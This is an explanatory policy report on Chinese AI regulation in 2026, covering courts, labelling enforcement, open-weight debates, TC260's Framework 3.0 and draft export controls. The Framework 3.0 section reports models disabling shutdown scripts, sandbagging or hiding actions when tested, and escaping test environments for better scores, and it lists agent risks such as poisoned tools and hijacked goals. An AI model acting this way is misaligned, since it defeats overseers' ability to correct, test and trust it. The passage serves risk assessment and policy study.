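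Courts have more experience with copied voices, faces and pictures. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in a dispute over an AI-generated imitation of a person's voice, according to Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*. Under the 2026 opinion, training a model on someone's voice without permission to produce a recognisable imitation violates that person's rights. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that the same applies to recognisable avatars. A provider that receives proper notice of the infringement and fails to act promptly may have to pay for the resulting harm. A user who deliberately prompts the model to produce the infringing content may also be liable.

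Copyright is less settled. In February 2023 a man surnamed Li used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make a picture of a girl at dusk, and posted it online. Another user, surnamed Liu, cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture in an article. Li sued and won. According to the Beijing Internet Court's collection of typical AI cases (2025), Li had chosen the model, the prompts and the settings, and a test before the judges showed that changing a few of them produced a different picture. The court concluded that the image reflected Li's choices and judgement, so copyright law protected it. It also noted that only people and organisations can be authors.

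Other judges need not follow this, because typical cases guide courts without binding them. According to National Law Review, those not designated by the Supreme People's Court may carry limited authority. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court declined to decide whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted. It also left open whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, a question that could be very expensive for them. The court acknowledged serious disagreement during drafting.

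### What officials punished in 2026

Most of the published enforcement concerns content. On 12 February 2026 the CAC concluded a group of investigations into platforms that had carried unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. On 28 April it named the ByteDance products Jimeng, Maoxiang and Jianying, a video editor known abroad as CapCut, after inspectors found that they failed to label AI content effectively, according to Jiang (2026) in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*.

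The penalties included questioning, orders to fix the problems and warnings, and officials also punished the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). These measures are mild for a company of ByteDance's size, but by publicly criticising one of China's most important AI companies, regulators showed that they don't enforce the labelling rules only against small companies. Three months later, Doubao was sending its companion users to Maoxiang, one of the apps that the CAC had criticised.

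Users have received the most penalties. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) records the removal of more than 98,000 social media accounts by early May. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a wider campaign against misinformation, impersonation, violence and content harmful to minors. By the start of September, officials and platforms had removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. Both pages are AI-written summaries of news reports, so the figures are best treated as approximate. They also can't be added together, because nobody has published how far the campaigns overlap.

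Some of this work protects people from harm, such as fraud using cloned voices or violent versions of familiar cartoons that children can come across. In early 2026 WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, took down thousands of AI videos, including some with harmful or explicit material aimed at minors. But they also removed videos that distorted classic literature, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Content on Chinese Platforms Causes Harm and Triggers Regulatory Crackdown* (2026). A total of removed posts doesn't show how many were scams and how many were satire.

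The possible fines also give some indication of the government's priorities. A companion app whose violation leads to a user's death faces a fine of up to 200,000 yuan under the July measures, unless another law sets a higher one. An operator that leaves prohibited information online can face up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law, fifty times as much. The gap is partly because ministries can set only small fines on their own authority, while a statute can set large ones. ByteDance probably worries far more about regulators' power to suspend registrations or close a service than about either fine.

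No developer in these announced cases was punished for failing to test whether its model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or for publishing weights whose safeguards were easy to remove. Singer and Sheehan suggest that detailed technical rules may suit large-scale threats and that lawsuits may suit continuing harm to individuals. China has so far written its most detailed rules about individuals' feelings and children's screen time, and has addressed the largest threats mostly through guidance.

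Published penalties show only part of what officials do. If someone from the CAC privately asked Moonshot to explain Kimi K3's hacking ability before the company released the weights, the conversation would not appear in any of these totals.

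## 2026: Beijing weighs the risks of powerful open models

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities until 2030. Most of its passages on AI safety strengthen existing measures, such as algorithm registration, security assessments and ethics guidelines. Its call for "full AI lifecycle risk management" is broader, at least on paper, because a model's lifecycle begins long before a chatbot is registered. The plan also tells officials to explore ways of developing artificial general intelligence. Concordia AI sees more attention to safety than in the previous plan, but no sharp break in policy. It reviewed all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and reports none about the dangers of publishing model weights.

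Support for open models came separately, in the annual Government Work Report, where Premier Li Qiang credited Chinese models with leading the global open-source ecosystem and promised to support open-source communities. The report also called for better AI governance, which no earlier edition had done. Some delegates at the same meetings were more alarmed, including the heads of two competing security companies. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, warned of "hacker agents", and Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Both men's companies sell protection against such attacks, but events soon made their warnings look less self-serving.

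In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. A Chinese company might have a similar model within months and post it on Hugging Face. On 8 July Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts thought Chinese regulators might respond. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, said China might make "the same calculation as the US" and judge such models too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

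China's commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), which cites Reuters, the options went as far as barring their public release.

### Xi's speech and its readers

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) is the official English text. Xi made four main points. The first, on openness, included a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The second was that AI must be "secure and controllable", and Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The other two concerned cultural diversity and international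 governance. Near the end, Xi called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control".

Some listeners took the line on open source as a decision in favour of open weights. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who wrote part of the conference account by Graylin and colleagues, makes the most careful case for a similar view. Loke considers openness central to all four points and regards it as a long-term commitment that grew out of years of American technology sanctions. But Loke also thinks it hardly matters whether future Chinese AI is released as open weights, because companies could share know-how and infrastructure instead. So even on this favourable reading, Xi did not promise that developers may keep publishing their best models.

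Webster disagrees that the speech settled anything, concluding that the government wants both security and openness but has not yet decided how to balance them. Xi put the two side by side, as Chinese leaders usually do. In 2014 he had called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and the Interim Measures contain a similar formula.

Webster's reading fits the text better, since Xi named no level of risk at which openness should be limited. But it would fit almost any later policy equally well, so officials' actions that month are more informative. They let Moonshot publish Kimi K3's weights only days after the British and American warning about the model's safeguards.

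In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought China was not ready to give up open source, because the popularity of its models offered a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But Schaefer expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

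Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the same collection, knows of no earlier occasion on which Xi applied the phrase "loss of control" specifically to AI. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems running amok, but finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about the same failures as Western safety researchers. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used a broader idea of control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

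People at the conference gave conflicting impressions of how far this concern had spread. A leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Graylin account, that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts near the regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from the companies' priorities. Xi's speech may gradually change this, because a ministry that wants money or authority for frontier testing can now quote him.

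### What could lead to a clampdown

Webster doubts that the Party will restrict open weights once dissidents can use them to escape its controls, though many foreign observers expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts. A dissident could run a small model at home and retrain it to discuss forbidden subjects, but the model would help more with writing a leaflet than with getting it past the censors. Discontent strong enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the Party with or without AI.

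Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible trigger. A Chinese model that helped cause a catastrophe abroad could also damage the country's reputation, and Webster compares the possible recriminations with those over the Covid pandemic. But Webster gives two reasons why officials might tolerate more risk than outsiders expect: China is already very vulnerable to foreign spies and saboteurs, including American ones with access to stronger closed models, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model.

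A senior engineer at Zhipu went further in an interview for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation report (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The engineer argued that publishing weights changes little, because most people can't run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. Zhipu benefits from publishing, and the argument is weaker than it sounds. In the British tests, a full simulated attack with Zhipu's own GLM-5.2 cost about $46, and people who can't afford the hardware can rent it for a few hours. The argument works better against fears of a long campaign by thousands of agents, which would need far more computing power.

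Open models can also help defenders. After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's defenders used GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had refused their requests for help. This gives foreign companies a good reason to want Chinese weights, but it may matter less to Beijing, since Chinese developers could give an unpublished model to the country's own banks and power companies.

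The first demonstration of biological misuse might suddenly alarm leaders, even if it took place safely in a laboratory. Webster points out that officials could respond without banning open releases. For example, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The first option is much more promising for open-weight models, because users can easily remove refusals.

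The Chinese scholar Huang Li prefers a list of models that developers may not publish. According to Cheung and Wang, it would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. The wording on flaws could cover most strong coding models, because finding bugs is an ordinary part of coding. A usable rule would need a threshold, such as finding flaws that skilled people with existing tools had missed.

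Chinese experts told Webster that being behind helps China manage the risk of loss of control, because American developers will probably run into any extraordinary danger first and Beijing can then block a similar Chinese release. This depends on the Americans noticing the problem and making it public, and on the length of the gap. Webster put the gap at roughly six months in August, but it had shrunk to about three for Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December.

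The remaining trigger is commercial and strategic. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights currently serve China's interests because the country is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. Foreign developers improve published models at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Cheung and Wang add that the Chinese government, banks and armed forces can run models offline on secret data if they have the weights. That is true, but these institutions could get the weights privately from a Chinese developer, so their needs are not a reason to publish them.

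Foreign adoption is therefore the better strategic argument for publishing models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, calls this approach "using technology to carry rules" and expects countries that build on Chinese models to come to accept Chinese technical standards too. Li Zixuan of Zhipu says the company has to publish its weights to reach Americans because they won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers.

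These advantages last only while China gains more from sharing the models than from keeping them to itself. If a company trained a model that gave its owner a large military or industrial lead, officials would have a reason to stop its release even if it were safe. This seems the most likely of the five triggers. The commerce ministry, which handles exports, held the meetings with companies, and its officials reportedly suggested making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak or steal AI technology. Arcesati could not tell whether such proposals came from concern about safety or about losing know-how to foreigners.

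Graylin offers three explanations for why the heads of Chinese laboratories still reported no pressure to close their models: the companies had not yet heard about the planned restriction, officials disagreed, or the restriction was narrower than a general ban. The last explanation matches the press reports best, since they concerned only foreign access to the most capable models.

### Sorting models into tiers

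Some Chinese scholars want a system that leaves most releases alone and controls the strongest. At a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers may open it after a filing.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers must pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
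- **Core technology that affects national security:** in principle, developers keep it closed, or open it only in a limited and strictly controlled way.

By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining similar ideas to the public. Cheung and Wang therefore see Beijing converging on a tiered approach, although they acknowledge that it had not reached legislation. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek adopted three tiers for its own releases in December.

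Even Chen's lowest tier would be stricter than the exemption that Zhu and colleagues praise, because a developer would have to file before openly releasing a basic model. The middle tier could replace the missing safety check if its assessment covered cyberattacks and weapons and someone could do it well. The Wire China warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models. Being too lenient puts a dangerous model on computers all over the world, which is a more serious mistake than losing a company some customers by being too cautious.

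### Framework 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and cyberattacks as becoming more automated, larger and more intelligent. It also warns that models have begun to speed up their own improvement, and asks whether humans will still be able to predict and control the pace and direction of that improvement.

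The most important change for the debate about open weights is a short passage on unreliable safeguards. Version 2.0 had covered inherited flaws and malicious versions, the concerns that Sheehan and Singer highlighted. TC260 now states plainly that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer has no way to repair every copy. In the same passage, it faults closed models because the company alone sets the safety rules, which outsiders find hard to audit and users can't adjust. TC260 doesn't conclude that either kind is safer.

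Agents get a category of their own, with four groups of risks:

| Part of the agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals the agent's credentials, or it has more access than its task requires |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the request, drifts from the plan or takes up an attacker's goal |
| Tools | A plug-in or outside service feeds it poisoned data or takes over its actions |
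| Memory | It stores false or sensitive information, which then corrupts later decisions or leaks |

An appendix on managing these risks runs to nine pages in the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices combined.

TC260 also treats agents as possible attackers. It describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but breaks rules, forms its own intention to attack and breaks into another system. In the worst case, this causes a large incident without warning. A text box gives examples of unexpected behaviour from industry reports. Some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, some performed worse on purpose or hid their actions when they recognised a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. In 2024 the committee had written about self-aware machines that might one day seize power. The new examples are much more useful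 to engineers, who can build a test for each one.

In the framework, TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority" and wants regulators to be tolerant of research and to use sandboxes, controlled trials in which companies can make mistakes without the usual consequences. It also promises timely action against dangers to national security and human survival, and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. It describes foreign export controls as a threat to the supply of chips and software. A month later, Chinese ministries proposed their own controls on AI technology.

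In a CCTV interview, reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes the framework as guidance rather than compulsory law, but also as a standard regulators can use to assess companies. The interviewer says it draws red lines for downloading and using open models. Because the framework is voluntary, these are only strong recommendations unless another rule enforces them. They also apply mainly to the people who install a model, while the developer decides whether to release it.

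Officials acknowledge that testing has not kept up. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC, told state media that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This would improve on self-assessment alone, though open models would also need tests with the guardrails removed.

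### Who would test the models

Official testing is still far from this. In July a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, because existing methods could not meet complex safety needs. According to Chen, the benchmark will score generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will stress-test the models under human oversight, and the tests will include jailbreak attempts.

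The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's filing standard also lists 31 risks, so the ministry is probably reusing that list. If so, the benchmark will omit the same extreme risks as the filing test. A common platform could still make Chinese companies' results easier to compare. Resistance to jailbreaks also matters for dangerous requests, but a test can measure this only if it includes such requests.

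China has people who could build harder tests. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, because it trains large models itself and knows how test results can mislead. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work more on identifying which dangers evaluators should look for. Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to keep asking for a single Chinese AI safety institute, since Beijing often spreads such work across several bodies.

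A network can do good research without giving anyone the power to hold back a model. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to submit a model before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also publishes models that compete with those it would evaluate.

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, found similar gaps in many countries. For its November 2026 report on frontier AI, researchers used public information to assess 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 indicators, including laws, institutions, evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation. Most countries did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical testing, checking that companies comply, and accountability.

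On several indicators, fewer than 30 percent of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements. These indicators included deployment controls, the sharing of incident and near-miss reports, and one that combines data, supply chains and open-source ecosystems. So China would not be unusual if it lacked a good system for open models. The executive summary gives no separate result for China, and the report warns against treating the assessment as a ranking.

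The method also limits what the results can show. The assessment measures whether a country has publicly verifiable arrangements, so a weak reporting system with published rules could score better than a good one that officials keep confidential. The data stop at 31 August, two weeks before Framework 3.0. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which all have an interest in how strict the rules become. A Cambridge researcher helped lead the work, and foreign groups such as SaferAI and the British Standards Institution contributed, which offers some protection against a flattering picture. There would be more protection if an outside team repeated the assessment and published scores for each country.

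### Has openness led to cooperation on safety?

Zhu and colleagues expect openness to produce the deep cooperation that enforcement requires. The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's most ambitious attempt at such cooperation so far. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, with UN secretary-general António Guterres present. Other founding members reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Framework 3.0 names the organisation as a platform for aligning rules and technical standards.

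The early benefits on offer from it have little to do with limiting dangerous models. In the speech celebrating its founding, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, regional centres for AI applications, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These may be valuable, and trained staff help a government judge a model's risks.

Graylin says critics see the organisation as a rival to the United Nations' talks, which had opened in Geneva ten days earlier, and as a way to tie poorer countries to Chinese standards. Others see it as a complement, because it offers much the same training and access to computing that the UN wants to fund. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and the others are right about the organisation's work. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before believing that it has real momentum,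 because China's earlier attempts at such bodies have not been very successful.

Talks between China and the United States are a harder test, because they have the most capable developers. In July, Triolo expected the two governments to hold their first discussion of safeguards for frontier models in September, around a planned summit between Xi and President Trump. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought AI safety might be one of the few subjects on which the two countries' interests had begun to overlap.

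Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin also heard a proposal for shared terms and reporting formats for AI incidents, so that two countries with different laws could understand each other in an emergency. Its precedent is the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies, despite not trusting each other, set rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. Graylin thinks talks would go further on cyber, biological and chemical misuse than on loss of control, which Chinese regulators still treat as a lower priority.

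Graylin heard about distrust more than any other obstacle. Chinese participants doubted that Washington would honour an agreement, and the request Graylin heard most often was for it to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Openness can add to distrust on the American side, as when Kimi K3's launch led to new calls in Washington to restrict Chinese models.

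## October to December 2026: Export licences and companies' own limits on release

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies and makes companies register before exporting any of them. Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's newsletter *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written during the talks. The options then ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For companies that publish their models' weights, the ministries chose something close to the lightest option.

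The controls would become part of a catalogue that the ministries have revised repeatedly since 2001. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more. In July 2025 the ministries added several battery technologies, and CSET reads this as confidence that China leads the world in them. The new draft adds 40 technologies, including 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power, another industry that Chinese companies lead. AI fits this pattern less well, because the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

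### The duty to register

The export controls are still a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December. But the duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It also covers exports that a company had started but not finished.

According to the official text, 商务部、科技部's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an exporter of a listed technology must register if:

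- it transfers ownership abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- it licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner or controller changes to a foreign one;
- the commerce ministry tells it to register for some other reason.

The rule on foreign owners may have been prompted partly by the case of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became popular in spring 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. The state planning agency forbade the deal in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗, argues that the affair did much to advance the new export controls. A company in the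 same position would now have to tell the commerce ministry before the sale if its technology was on the list.

Publishing weights fits the rule on licensing because a licence such as MIT gives permission to everyone, including people abroad. The announcement doesn't state this explicitly, but the commerce ministry treats open release as a form of export. The first two companies to register did so partly so that they could release weights openly.

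Applicants use the form to identify the exporter and recipient and to state the technology's destination, purpose and expected revenue. These questions suit a factory selling a manufacturing process. A developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face has no particular recipient or destination and may charge nothing. More importantly for safety, the main items that the ministries list don't cover a model's dangerous abilities or any test results.

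Registration is formally less strict than licensing. The announcement gives officials no grounds for refusing a registration, but it also sets no deadline for accepting one. A company that published its weights before its registration was accepted would be taking a risk.

### What the ministries want to ban

The commerce ministry proposes to ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict that of 26 across all three fields, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A with the ministry's spokesperson.

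The ministries would ban the export of any large model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category under the Data Security Law. They would also ban the export of high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep changing it. The spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could help attack sensitive systems or evade national defences, and might threaten humanity's common security if the wrong people obtained it.

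The ban on malicious code comes closest to a limit based on the harm a model can do. It clearly covers tools designed to produce malware, but how much further it reaches depends on interpretation, because most strong coding models can write some malicious code if a user gets past their refusals. If officials applied the ban to every such model, Chinese developers could hardly publish another competitive one. The ministry doesn't seem to intend this, as it promises that most AI technology will remain free to export.

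Technology for finding software flaws with AI would be restricted rather than banned. This is reasonable, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. The restriction leaves the same problem of deciding when a general coding model counts as a tool for finding flaws.

### Three tests for a large model

The draft would restrict a model of any size if its developer trained it on "important data", a category below core data, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Otherwise, a large model's core technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

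- training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top 10 in the world.

For the first condition, training compute can be estimated as roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many large models use only a small part of the network for each token.

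Take a hypothetical model with 2.7 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for each token, trained on 40 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25

This is only about a seventh of the compute threshold. To reach it, the developer would have to train the same model on some 278 trillion tokens. But the model has 2.7 trillion parameters, so the size test catches it anyway. Changing the design gives quite different results:

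| Hypothetical model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Caught by compute or size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.7 trillion | 60 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | Size |
| Fewer idle parameters | 1.9 trillion | 60 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 | Neither |
| All parameters active | 500 billion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute |

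The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Reinforcement learning and other later training add to the total, but the original model would cross the threshold only if these stages used about six times as much compute as the main run.

Parameters are easy to count, so officials and outsiders can check any published model against the size limit. But size is a poor guide to danger. A developer could cut the original model to 1.9 trillion parameters and might lose little of its hacking ability. Rong lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above the limit, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is below it with 1.6 trillion.

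The ranking test is meant to catch capable models that the other two tests miss. Rong places DeepSeek V4 Pro in the global top 10, but rankings depend on who makes them, as CAISI's and DeepSeek's conflicting results for V4 Pro showed. A company deciding whether it needs a licence would want to know which ranking officials will use.

A model's ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If ten developers released slightly better models, a restricted model could drop out of the top 10 without becoming less useful to an attacker. And as models improve, even the fifteenth best may be able to do things that worry governments today. A top-10 test makes more sense for protecting a country's most valuable technology than for limiting misuse.

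Under separate thresholds for agents, planning technology would be restricted if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, divide the work with at least 80 percent accuracy and complete the steps with at least 90 percent success. Systems would also be restricted if they can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or if they can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90 percent of the time. Rong thinks these thresholds could cover work agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transferred them abroad.

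These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on the tasks chosen for the test. An agent might succeed at 95 percent of steps when it books hotels and 60 percent when it repairs software. The commerce ministry lets the exporter choose the tasks, at least during the registration period.

The draft also covers the design of advanced chips and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Companies could still sell finished chips abroad, but Rong expects that they would need a licence to build a complete computing centre of that size in the Middle East or Southeast Asia.

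### When foreign access counts as an export

The commerce ministry's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a programmer in Brazil sends a question to a model on Moonshot's servers, an answer crosses the border but the weights stay where they are. The draft would therefore treat different ways of reaching the same restricted model differently:

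| Situation | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|
| Foreign user reaches the model through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Small-scale version runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Foreign customer installs an unpublished model on its own servers | Export that needs a licence |
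| Developer publishes a new model's weights | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Developer or someone else has already made the technology public | Outside the controls |

The distinction between access and transfer also makes some sense for safety, because a developer keeps control only of the service it hosts. The exception for models that run on a user's own device is harder to explain, because their weights do leave China. The ministry probably considers such models too small to matter, but its explanation doesn't define a "lightweight" deployment.

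Exempting published models is mostly a practical choice. Nobody could recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded, and a ban would only have hurt Chinese companies that help customers use it. The ministry says, more diplomatically, that the exemption is meant to create good conditions for international exchange. As Rong notes, ERNIE 5.0 doesn't qualify because Baidu kept its weights closed.

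The exception might perversely give developers a reason to publish their best models before the final rules arrive, in case those rules are stricter. It is also unclear how much a developer can change a published model before officials treat the result as new technology.

For future open models, automatic licences are the most important part of the plan. If Moonshot trained a successor with 3 trillion parameters after the catalogue took effect, it would have to determine that the model exceeds the size limit and apply for an automatic licence before publishing the weights. The ministry says such exports should be possible almost as soon as a company reports them. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin (财新网), also says future open releases can receive automatic licences.

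The ministry's explanation does not make this licence depend on a safety test. The ministries sorted technologies by importance, as Chen Bing had proposed in May, but left out the security assessment Chen had also proposed for frontier models.

If a foreign bank wants to install an unpublished model on its own servers, Moonshot needs a licence, which officials can refuse after examining the application. The licence is automatic if Moonshot releases the same weights to everyone, including the bank and any criminals. This difference makes little sense as a safeguard against misuse, but it makes good sense as industrial policy, because a private transfer may strengthen one foreign competitor, while an open release spreads Chinese technology and draws attention to its developer.

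The draft partly supports Zhu and colleagues' argument about openness. It explicitly mentions open release, which the clause behind the filing exemption does not, and the ministries promise to make such release easy. But it also treats some releases that previously needed no permission as exports that need a licence, even if the licence is automatic.

### The first registrations

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, six days after the announcement. By comparison, filing a chatbot in Beijing takes about two months on average.

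The news came almost entirely from that account. Stan reports that neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters, and that her own outlet had not verified the post. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and upcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad.

That detail suggests that officials examine little during registration. If a company can register models before releasing them, officials may be approving planned releases without knowing much about what each model can do. MiniMax might have already finished training those models, in which case officials could have asked for test results, but neither report mentions that they did.

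The account also makes registration sound more like permission. It said the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported this as state approval. The official text describes only a duty to provide information. If companies need to obtain a right, officials can presumably withhold it. The filing of chatbots is ambiguous in the same way.

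The registrations did not open foreign markets to either company. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people around the world were already using DeepSeek's models. They could do so through an app or website whether or not the company registered anything.

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) links the draft with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, whose weights were public by 22 October. Interconnects' index had listed the model since 4 September, so its release probably came before the announcement and is weak evidence of how the new registration duty affected open models.

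Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot launched it on 23 October, a week after the duty to register began, and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. In July, before the duty existed, Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launch. So if officials examined the new model before its release, they did not noticeably delay it. The October reports name only DeepSeek and MiniMax, and it is unclear whether Moonshot also registered.

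### Brake, formality or bargaining chip

People who expected Beijing to slow open releases can point to the powers the draft creates. Once a technology is on the restricted list, the commerce ministry can decide how freely to grant licences. It could keep automatic licences for ordinary models and end them for the strongest, probably without a new law. It can already order companies to register in situations the announcement doesn't list.

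The timing supports this reading to some extent. In early June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank. A month later, news broke that Beijing was considering its own controls. FDD takes this as a sign of growing concern in Beijing about Chinese models' hacking abilities. Washington had removed its controls by then, which shows that a government can introduce such measures for a particular danger and drop them within weeks.

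So far, though, the controls have been more like a formality for open models. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days, and the strongest Chinese open-weight model came out close to its developer's usual schedule. Yuyuan Tantian told companies they could continue doing business abroad as usual. An analyst quoted by 财联社 even thought the rules would help Chinese companies, because foreign customers had been unsure about the legal risks of Chinese models and could now see a working procedure.

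The founder of a Chinese start-up that sells to businesses abroad similarly said that small companies had been cautious because they had to judge for themselves what was legal. The new procedure gives them an example to follow, but exporters still have to decide whether their own technology is on the list. That may be harder for a start-up with one good agent than for Alibaba, which can afford a legal department.

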